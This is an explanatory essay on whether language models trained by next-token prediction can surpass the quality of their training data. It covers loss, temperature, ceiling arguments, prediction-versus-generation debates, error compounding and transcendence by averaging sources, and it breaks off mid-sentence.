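# How next-token prediction can yield capabilities beyond the quality of the training data

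## What does next-token prediction train a model to do?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. To produce a sentence, an essay or a piece of software, the program picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. Developers first train the models to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Whether this training limits a model to being at best as good as the people it imitates depends on details that the phrase "predicting the next word" leaves out.

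### Tokens, base models and post-training

A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may read as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. This is probably one reason why the model DeepSeek-V3, in ten trials reported in the paper, answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds the word contains. The context is the text that precedes the next token, including any prompt from a user. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the example of the context "The food was", after which a model might assign high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland".

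Forecasts for single tokens combine into a forecast for a whole text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write the probability of a text as a product,

$$p(x_0, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is its context. It works in the other direction too: any probability distribution over documents implies probabilities for the next word. For that reason Kalai and colleagues think that the "autocomplete" description has little statistical significance. People also produce one word at a time.

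During training, a program takes a stretch of real text, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those tokens more probable. Training does not specify how the model should compute these probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates this with research by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line as helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares the quantities by rotating those curves. Claude developed this method during training, without an engineer writing it.

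A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model, and any further training is called post-training. Developers may tune the model on hand-picked answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a second model that estimates which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. The well-known chatbots have all gone through post-training, so next-token prediction alone doesn't fully explain what they can do. But the argument for a human ceiling is mainly about base models.

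### Why honest forecasts have the lowest loss

The quantity that training drives down is the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came, averaged over the text. For a model $\hat{p}$ and texts $x$ from the distribution $p$ of the training data, Kalai and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right].$$

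The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit for a token the model gave a probability of one half, two bits for a probability of one quarter, and zero for a probability of one. If the model gave a probability of zero to a token that then appears, the loss is infinite.

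Suppose token A follows a certain context 70% of the time and token B 30% of the time, and nothing in the context indicates which will come next. A prediction's average loss is then 0.7 times its loss when A comes next plus 0.3 times its loss when B does.

| Forecast for A / B | Cost when A comes | Cost when B comes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
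| 70 / 30 | 0.51 bits | 1.74 bits | 0.88 bits |
| 90 / 10 | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 1.10 bits |
| 100 / 0 | 0 bits | infinite | infinite |

A forecast has the lowest average loss when it matches the true frequencies. If A comes up 70% of the time and B 30%, moving the forecast from 70/30 to 90/10 lowers the loss a little each time A comes up but raises it far more each time B does. If $q$ is the forecast probability of A, the average loss is $-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q)$, which reaches its minimum only at $q = 0.7$.

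The same holds for any true probabilities, because the logarithmic loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines this as a scoring method under which forecasting the true probabilities gives a better expected score than any other forecast. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) applies the idea to each token and shows that the loss is at its minimum only when the model's probabilities match those of the data after every context. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* reaches the same result by splitting the loss into a constant and a divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. In the example, the constant is 0.88 bits, the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. Training can reduce only the divergence, which is 0.12 bits for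 the 50/50 forecast and 0.22 bits for the 90/10 forecast.

Real models fall short of the optimum because data are finite, optimisation is imperfect and a network cannot represent everything. Calibration is a partial check on how close they come. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They drew many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. They suggest this is because a model that was 70% confident on questions it got right only 60% of the time could reduce its loss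 by moving some probability away from its most probable answers, and training should make such an easy improvement. Calibration broke down after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, and also when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

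However, a well-calibrated model can still match the data poorly. A model that gives every string the same probability passes the minimal calibration test of Kalai and colleagues without any knowledge of the language. The loss measures how well a model predicts what people write, not whether what they write is true. If 70% of the writers in some context repeat a misconception, the forecast with the lowest expected loss gives that misconception a probability of 70%.

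### Temperature, or how a forecast becomes an answer

A forecast of 70/30 is not yet an answer. The simplest way to get one is to draw a token at random in those proportions. A setting called temperature changes the proportions first: it raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the notation of Karan and Du, with $\alpha = 1/\tau$,

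$$p_{\text{temp}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x_{<t})^{\alpha}}.$$

At temperature 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, each probability is squared, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84/16. As the temperature falls to zero, the split approaches 100/0, and sampling always picks the most likely token. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At 2, the 70/30 split becomes roughly 60/40.

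The 84/16 split predicts the text less well than 70/30, with a loss of 0.98 bits compared with 0.88. It may give much better answers, though, even if what the model has learned is unchanged. If A is the correct answer, accuracy rises from 70% to 84%, and to 100% at temperature zero, but if A is a common mistake, the error rate rises by the same amounts.

Karan and Du measured the effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model, on the competition problems in MATH500, without any further training. The model solved 49.6% of the problems when they drew tokens in the learned proportions and 69.0% when they used a low temperature. Their own sampling method, which favours whole answers of high probability over single tokens of high probability, raised this to 74.8% but generated almost nine times as many tokens.

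Sharpening individual tokens can make a model less accurate even when sharpening whole responses would make it more accurate. In a toy example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model computing 2+2 starts by planning with probability 0.4 or guessing with probability 0.6. At temperature 0.25, it starts with a guess about 84% of the time. If we add the assumption that a plan always leads to the answer 4, while a guess leads to 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, then sampling from the learned probabilities gives the right answer 60% of the time, and sampling at temperature 0.25 gives it only 44% of the time. Temperature 0.25 raises token probabilities to the fourth power. Raising the probabilities of whole responses to the same power gives the right answer 89% of the time, because planning and answering 4 is the most likely single response, with probability 0.4 compared with 0.2 for each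 of the three guesses.

A test score always measures a model's learned probabilities together with the method used to draw answers from them, so a claim about what a model "can" do needs to specify both.

### The argument for a human ceiling

The training loss gives a strong reason to expect that a model cannot exceed the quality of its data. The loss is lowest only when the model's predictions match the distribution of the data, so ideal training would produce a perfect imitation of the human writers, mistakes included. Any departure from them counts as an error. A model trained only on beginners' chess games would have a very high loss if it put nearly all its probability on the move a grandmaster would choose, because beginners seldom play that move. More data and a larger network would not help, because they would bring the model's predictions closer to the beginners' play.

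*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument for this view before disputing it. The process that generated the data is a perfect model of itself, and no other model can achieve a higher expected likelihood, so a model should not learn any property that played no part in generating the data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues grant that someone could reasonably conclude from this that training on human data cannot take AI past human intelligence, but they reply that predicting a text can demand more than producing it did. Base models do reproduce mistakes in practice. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of false statements because large collections of text contain many factual errors, which base models repeat.

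Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of the ceiling. In their set-up $k$ sources, meaning people or programs whose output makes up the training data, answer questions, and each answer in the data is equally likely to come from any of them. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any distribution. Minimising the loss then gives exactly the average of the sources,

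$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x),$$

where $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that source $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. The expected score of an average of distributions is the average of their scores, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Two sources who are right 80% and 60% of the time yield a model that is right 70% of the time. On these assumptions the ceiling is lower than people who invoke it tend to suppose. The perfect imitator falls short of its best source and performs like the average one.

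The proof covers only answers sampled at temperature 1. It also assumes that every source is equally likely to have answered any given question. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption, a model might outperform the best source.

Some serious researchers still defend this conclusion. David Silver, who played a central role in Google DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has left to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers large language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge, and is pursuing systems that learn by trial and error instead. Some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to become much more capable.

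### Three meanings of "beyond the data"

Silver's doubt and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues concern different limits on performance. If a group of writers averages 55 on a 100-question exam and the best of them scores 80, a model that learns from their answers and scores 65 is *better than the average source*. Perfect imitation at temperature 1 would score only 55 on average.

A model that scores 85 is better than the best single source, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence. The model doesn't need any knowledge that the writers lacked. If the best writer scores 80, but at least one writer has the right answer to each of 95 questions, the model could score up to 15 points more than the best writer by taking each answer from someone who has it.

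The claim that a model is *better than all the sources together could do* is much stronger, and a score of 96 would not establish it. The model would have to beat whatever the writers could work out by pooling all they know. If one writer knows half of the facts that a question requires and another knows the other half, the two together could answer a question that neither could answer alone. One might test this for an exam by having the writers work together, but nobody can do that with the people who wrote a large part of the internet, so claims about this standard are hard to prove or refute. Silver's aim of an AI that surpasses humans in every meaningful way involves this standard. A chess model that learned from weak players and beat every one of them would disprove a ceiling at the best single source, but Silver could accept that result without changing his mind.

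## Is predicting text harder than writing it?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that predicting text is harder than writing it. He disputes the ceiling argument's assumption that a predictor, like a copyist, needs no more skill than the original author. GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of models, but his point applies to language models in general. He asks readers to imagine guessing the next word of every text on the internet. He thinks this task keeps getting harder past the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it, because a writer only has to produce some plausible text, while a predictor has to anticipate the particular text that the writer produced.

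### Yudkowsky's cases

His first examples are mathematical. The internet probably has a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. It probably also has lists of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function quickly turns any text into a short scrambled string, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. Someone who starts from the original texts can fill a page with such pairs in seconds, but predicting the page from left to right requires reversing the function.

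Yudkowsky contrasts next-token prediction with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could pass by inventing a text, hashing it, and outputting the hash followed by the text. A next-token predictor can't lower its loss by inventing a valid pair, because its loss depends on the text that actually follows the hash it is given.

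In other cases the writer records a fact that a predictor would have to work out. A scientist who reports that patients lost 3.1 kg has read the number off a table. To give that number a high probability in advance, a predictor would have to judge from the introduction and methods how the experiment would turn out, which the scientist may not have been able to do. Researchers have since tested models on the results of unpublished studies. Similarly, news reporters write down events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general claim that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow".

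*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. In one history, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later has a fever. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict accurately how the disease progresses in many such patients, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, even though the doctors who wrote the histories had none.

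People also spend hours or days on some texts, while a model computes each token in a fixed number of steps, one for each layer of its network. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write but that the model has to predict on the fly.

Yudkowsky's last cases concern mistakes and whims. Making an error takes no insight, but predicting which error someone will make takes a good deal. If an observer who can do this plays the person on stage and makes the same errors, that doesn't show that she is equally error-prone. Yudkowsky also imagines someone making up nonsense words and a mind that gives a probability of 20% to the next one, "mongo". That prediction has a loss of 2.3 bits, compared with about 23.5 bits for guessing five random letters.

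Skill helps much more with predicting some text than other text. Much of tomorrow's news depends on facts that appear nowhere in today's text, so no predictor could remove that uncertainty. Errors can be easy to predict. A model can learn how common a misconception is by counting, without knowing that it is one. It's harder to predict that a student who dropped a minus sign two lines ago will now write 4 instead of −4, because the predictor has to follow the student's calculation. Even then, a model that predicts the error will write it when continuing the student's work, so the extra ability lowers the loss without improving the answer.

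### Two primes and their product

Suppose a writer picks two 100-digit primes at random, $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $N$, and writes down $N$, $p$ and $q$ in that order. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second. It finds each prime by testing random numbers until one is prime, and multiplying the two primes is even faster.

A predictor reads the line from left to right. The digits of $N$ look almost random, so the loss is about $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits per digit, or about 660 bits for 200 digits. Even an ideal predictor can hardly do better, because the writer chose at random.

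Next comes $p$. To a predictor that cannot factor $N$, these digits look just as random, and they add 332 bits of loss. Using the fact that $p$ is prime reduces this only slightly, since there are about $4 \times 10^{97}$ primes with 100 digits, and spreading the probability evenly over them still gives a loss of 324 bits. A predictor that can factor $N$ can compute both primes, so its only possible uncertainty is which comes first. After that, $q$ is $N/p$, so any predictor that can divide can predict it with almost no loss.

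| Part of the line | Loss without factoring | Loss with factoring |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ (200 digits) | about 660 bits | about 660 bits |
| $p$ (100 digits) | about 330 bits | at most 1 bit |
| $q$ (100 digits) | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the writer had put the two primes first, each would have had a loss of about 330 bits and the product almost none, for a total of about 660 bits. Both orders contain the same information, so the additional 330 bits when the product comes first are divergence (loss that a better predictor could remove) rather than uncertainty in the data.

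Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that no fast algorithm can factor the product of two large random primes more than 1% of the time. "Fast" means that running time grows only as a power of the number's length. A program that chooses the primes first can generate such lines quickly and with exactly the right probabilities. But for large enough numbers, any fast program that draws one token at a time from its forecast produces output that differs almost completely from the true distribution, with a statistical distance of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. So if factoring is as hard as people believe, this kind of text is easier to write than to predict.

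The ceiling argument doesn't cover this case. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues, under which a perfect imitator performs like the average source, assumes that the sources answer questions put to them. Nobody asked the writer of the prime list to factor $N$, and the writer knew the factors before producing $N$. A model with the lowest possible loss on such lists would factor a new number typed in by a user, which the writer couldn't do, while still imitating the data perfectly. The same can happen wherever the hard part of a text comes last and the writer didn't work it out from what came before, as in the case histories and the results sections.

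So the loss can keep falling as a model's ability rises past the human level, but that doesn't mean a real network will get there. Factoring a 200-digit number takes specialised software years of processor time, far more than a network uses for one token. Yudkowsky himself says that a GPT obviously won't be able to factor the product of primes of any significant size.

### People and models at the same guessing game

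However, models passed people at predicting ordinary web text years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a website that showed a passage one token at a time and asked players to guess the next one. The 60 players, mostly untrained, made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text, and GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

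The game put people at some disadvantage because models split text into odd fragments, and the players had not studied the system. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the filter removed the fragments or because it also removed rare names, which models know better than people do. They also found that GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J did about as well on passages held out of their training data as on passages from it, so memorising is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

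The training loss depends on the probabilities a model assigns, not just on which token it ranks first. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities, so a second game showed 54 people two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by a small model, and asked how likely each was. From 1,640 such comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the players' perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. The estimate was worse than the perplexity of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. This result is weaker than the first game's because players could choose only among 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring confusing, and the method heavily penalises people who are bad at stating probabilities, even if they understand the text.

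Earlier estimates had suggested that people predict text better than language models. A 2020 presentation put human perplexity at about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the human figure, which they traced to a curve that another team had fitted to much weaker models and extrapolated far beyond them. Their results agreed with the closest earlier experiment, in which 50 people predicting the words of a podcast were right 28% of the time and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time.

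GPT-2 was better than people at predicting web text but plainly worse at writing it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a coherent writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to account for all the plausible ones, including quirks that no reader would care about.

Predicting text better than people do may not require much reasoning either. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models could do so because they store more general knowledge than people, and still be poor at planning. Later work supports the first of these points. Psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word is to a reader, then compare the estimates with reading times. Up to a point, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better, but since about 2022 the relationship has reversed. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make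 LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) argue that models now predict words much better than readers can, for two reasons.

One difference between language models and human readers is long-term memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", but many readers are not. Names of this sort were much more predictable for models than for readers, and the gap was larger for larger models.

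The other is short-term memory. A model has access to every earlier word in its context without loss of detail. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words a probability close to 1, but people predict them much less accurately. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation observational and preliminary, and propose experiments that would vary memory directly. But the explanation fits the guessing game well. A model that has stored every birthplace and has access to every earlier word can be superhuman at prediction without having worked out anything that people could not.

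### Disputes over the post

Yudkowsky ends *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by calling it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human, which is a stronger claim than his examples need. A critical comment under the post objects that this compares things of different types. Part of what brains do is predict signals from the senses, and predicting the retina's activity perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, since both would require understanding nearly everything. A fair comparison therefore has to specify how well each task must be done. Neither task is harder if the standards are predicting sensory input well enough to live as a person and predicting text as well as GPT-4, because people meet only the first standard and GPT-4 meets only the second.

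Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant to rank the two tasks in the abstract, and he agreed that such a ranking would be false. He was answering people who reason that an AI trained to imitate human text has no use for abilities that humans lack. Other commenters defended him on this reading, arguing that human ability isn't enough to predict text perfectly, so training still favours improvements beyond it. A later reviewer accepted this but accused the post of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and falling back on a modest one when challenged. The reviewer thought the post showed that GPTs are trained on a prediction task, but not that they are what its title claims. They preferred another post, "Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No.", for making the modest claims better and avoiding the unsupported bold ones.

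The critic is right about the sentence, but Yudkowsky's narrower claim still holds. The claim is modest because, as one defender remarked, the same is true of practically every task, including chess and computing digits of pi. Greater skill at chess still brings better results beyond the level of the best human player, but we can't infer from this how strong a given chess program will become.

Another objection is that texts like the prime list are too rare to matter. Suppose 15 trillion tokens of training text included a million such lines. Learning to factor would save 330 million bits, or about 0.00002 bits per token. In the tests by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-J had a perplexity of 12.5 on held-out text, or a loss of about 3.6 bits per token. For a model like that, reducing the loss on all other text by 1% would save more than 1,600 times as many bits as learning to factor.

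A model can also lower its loss somewhat without solving these problems. It can learn that large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which saves 1.3 bits on the last digit, and otherwise spread its probability evenly. For hashes, it can learn the usual length and which characters occur. After that, its predictions barely improve until it can factor the number or reverse the hash. Training improves a network in small steps, each of which has to lower the loss a little, and hardly any partial progress toward factoring or reversing a hash does so.

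I find no good reply to this objection for primes and hashes, but the medical case is different because even partial understanding lowers the loss. A model that notices that bat farmers with a cough get a fever somewhat more often than other patients has a lower loss than one that doesn't, and noticing how the timing depends on age lowers it further. Ordinary text also contains far more medicine, history and argument than lists of primes. If training does make models more capable than their sources, we should expect to see it in subjects like these.

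Limits on the network, the data and the computing power may still keep a model far from the best possible forecast. *Quick Thoughts on Language Models* argues that Yudkowsky's nonsense words show that the limit of performance is far above human level, but leave open whether scaling up current methods gets anywhere close to it. One of Yudkowsky's defenders conceded that a system's design matters more than its minimum loss for predicting what it will achieve. The reviewer who made the motte-and-bailey charge added that the question had become academic by 2024, because developers no longer trained their models only to predict human text.

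### Drift over long texts

Even an excellent predictor might write badly, because the context it predicts from changes after training. During training, the context is always text from the data, but when the model generates an answer, more and more of the context is text it wrote itself. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* stresses that critics often fail to distinguish these two situations.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known critic of autoregressive language models, which generate text token by token. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated this criticism at New York University in September 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a reply to him, quotes a summary of his argument by a commenter called Razied. According to the summary, each token a model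 generates takes it slightly further from the human text it was trained on. In Razied's example, a model analyzing a chess game writes that White has taken the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books don't contain mistakes like that, so the model has never learned how to continue after one. It goes on as if the statement were true, and its later moves make less and less sense.

LeCun's formula is short. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of acceptable answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is acceptable is then

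$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-token answer is acceptable 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal treatment, builds in the second assumption by defining the distance between an output and the correct text so that later tokens can never reduce it. Under that definition, a model gets no credit for writing "wait, the queen is still there" and correcting its analysis.

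Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the formula from another side. They argue that most tokens are almost certain once the context is long enough, and that errors concentrate on a few decisive ones. With $k$ decisive tokens, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates on decisive and other tokens. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 decisive ones with an error rate of 1%, and the others are safe, it is correct 82% of the time. An error rate of 1% on all 1,000 tokens would give 0.004%. In their model, $k$ grows more slowly than the length of the text, so accuracy falls more slowly than LeCun's formula implies.

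Experiments partly support LeCun. *LongProc* (2025) tested models on long step-by-step procedures and found that, in most cases, the error rate per step rose with length, which is worse than constant independent errors would produce. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a rising error rate, on repetitive tasks with one correct output. Its fitted growth factors were between 1.003 and 1.10, where 1 would mean a constant error rate. Under the fitted formula, any factor above 1, however small, eventually makes accuracy fall sharply.

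*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looked at the cause. The models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total, which required no planning. They made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the context, much as Razied's chess example suggests. Asking a model to check its own work didn't fully fix this. Showing it only the most recent steps helped a lot, but that works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier steps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models in the experiment had the same problem, but it disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering.

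Drift therefore does occur, and the simple formula sometimes underestimates it. But the formula describes errors that a model can't recover from, and models that reason before answering can avoid building on their own mistakes. Developers mostly teach that kind of reasoning in post-training, so the objection is stronger against base models than against the systems people use.

### What Cao and Vempala prove

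Cao and Vempala's main result is a theoretical reply to the drift argument. They ask whether a model that is good at predicting one token must also be good at generating the next $k$ tokens. They measure generation quality with a *distinguisher*, a test that takes a stretch of genuine text and the $k$ tokens after it and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might check whether a calculation is correct. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and how often it does for the real ones. If no test of a certain size has an advantage greater than $\epsilon$, the model is $\epsilon$-indistinguishable from the data for tests of that size.

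The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running internal state. By this theorem, minimising the next-token loss over networks of limited size, and trying only two sizes, yields an $\epsilon$-indistinguishable model with a probability of at least 90%. The required network size grows as a power of $k$, $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the tests, but doesn't depend on the length of the document.

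The proof turns every successful test into an improvement of the model. Suppose a test has advantage $\alpha$ against a model $q$. Lowering the probability of the continuations that the test flags gives a new model $q'$, whose loss $L$ satisfies

$$L(q') \le L(q) - \frac{\alpha^2}{4k}.$$

Cao and Vempala show that a slightly larger network can carry out this correction. So if a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by at least $\epsilon^2/4k$, no test has an advantage above $\epsilon$. The loss starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of size increases can lower it by that much. If one picks the starting size at random from a long enough list, the next increase will probably lower the loss by less than that, and nobody has to find the test or know what it checks.

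The conditions are demanding:

- Today's large models are mostly transformers, and the theorem covers recurrent networks.
- Training has to find the lowest loss available at the given size. Ordinary training comes with no such guarantee.
- The loss is an average over the true distribution of texts. Cao and Vempala leave open how much data a real learner would need.
- The tests are themselves recurrent networks of limited size and running time, so a more powerful test might still tell the difference.
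- Each window of $k$ tokens follows a genuine piece of text. The result covers a whole answer only if the answer fits into the window.

The last condition matters most for drift. The theorem rules out noticeable decay within $k$ tokens of a real prompt, but it doesn't cover token 50,000 of a text the model has been writing by itself unless $k$ is that large. The network's size stays moderate as $k$ grows, but the upper bound on its running time grows extremely fast. With $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the bound has about 4,000 digits, though some kinds of text may need far less time.

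A model that is indistinguishable from its data is also no better than that data. The theorem can still imply abilities that the writers lacked, for the same reason the prime list does. A small network can check a list of prime factors by testing that each is prime and multiplying them. A model with the lowest loss for its size must therefore pass that check nearly as often as the real text does, so it has to factor the numbers. Cao and Vempala discuss this case and conclude that an exponential running time appears unavoidable for such texts.

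## Can a model outperform everyone it imitates by averaging out their errors?

A model can outperform all of its sources if they make different mistakes. Unlike predicting the list of primes, this requires no ability beyond those the sources used. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a chess game in an auditorium. Ben, who has never played before, faces Shannon, a slightly below-average player rated 1400. The audience wants Ben to win, so everyone shouts a suggestion before each of his moves. They are weak players, rated 1000, who all blunder now and then, but rarely at the same moment. If Ben always plays the loudest suggestion, he avoids most of the blunders and plays better than anyone in the audience.

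*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill denoising. The errors are the noise, and they cancel out because each source makes different ones.

### From averages to votes

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence in terms of average scores. Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $R(f)$ be the average reward that a predictor $f$ earns on the test questions. A model $\hat{f}$ that learned from the sources $f_1, \dots, f_k$ transcends them if

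$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R(f_i).$$

Only the averages count. A model that came second to a different source on every question could still transcend them all.

By the ceiling theorem, a model that imitates its sources perfectly and samples at temperature 1 can't outperform the best of them if each is equally likely to have answered any given question, because its expected score is only the average of theirs.

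At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest average probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that if this rule beats the best source, so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold, because the score approaches the zero-temperature score as the temperature falls. They describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the sources. More exactly, it is a plurality vote, in which the winning answer needs more support than any other but not half the votes, and a source that is unsure between two answers can split its vote.

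The paper also calls low temperature necessary for transcendence in this setting, which slightly overstates the theorem. The theorem only shows that a model can't transcend its sources by sampling from the unchanged probabilities. Suppose every source chooses among five answers, picking the right one 10% of the time and the same wrong one 90% of the time. A very high temperature, though hardly useful in practice, amounts to random guessing, which would score 20% and beat every source.

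A model can also outperform a single person it imitates. Suppose that person picks an answer at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise gives the right one. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and each question has ten possible answers, the person is right 19% of the time and gives each wrong answer 9% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature zero always gives the person's most frequent answer, so it gets every question right. The same result holds for any $\rho$ below 1.

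Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for specialists who know their own field and guess at random outside it. Suppose there are ten specialists with fields of equal size, and each question has five possible answers. On a test that covers all the fields equally, each specialist scores 28%, with full marks on their own tenth of the test and 20% on the rest. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess, so the average probability is 28% for the right answer and 18% for each wrong one. At temperature zero, the model again gets everything right. The test must cover at least two fields, or one specialist would already have a perfect score.

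In both cases, the errors are random guesses. Averaging can also remove errors that a source makes consistently, as long as other sources don't share them. Say one source gives the right answer 40% of the time, wrong answer A 55% and wrong answer B 5%, and a second source does the same with A and B swapped. At temperature zero, a model of either source alone would always be wrong. Averaging the two gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 30%, so a model of both would always be right.

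### An example with five answers

A vote among mediocre sources can produce a perfect model or a useless one, depending on how their errors are distributed. Suppose every question has one right answer and four wrong ones, and each source is right 40% of the time. If the sources spread their errors evenly, each wrong answer comes up 15% of the time, and the right answer wins the vote. If one wrong answer is a popular misconception that comes up 45% of the time, and the other three come up 5% of the time each, the misconception wins.

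| Temperature | Score if errors are spread evenly | Score if 45% of answers are the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 38% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The sources are equally accurate in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the right answer is more common than the most common mistake. When the two are almost equally common, a small change in the sources makes a large difference to the model's answers. The second column rises slightly at first, because squaring the probabilities mostly removes the rare mistakes, and then falls. A test at one moderate temperature could therefore suggest that denoising works for a question on which it fails at lower temperatures.

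These figures use the standard definition of temperature, under which each probability is raised to the power $1/\tau$. The formula in the paper is different. Zhang and colleagues write

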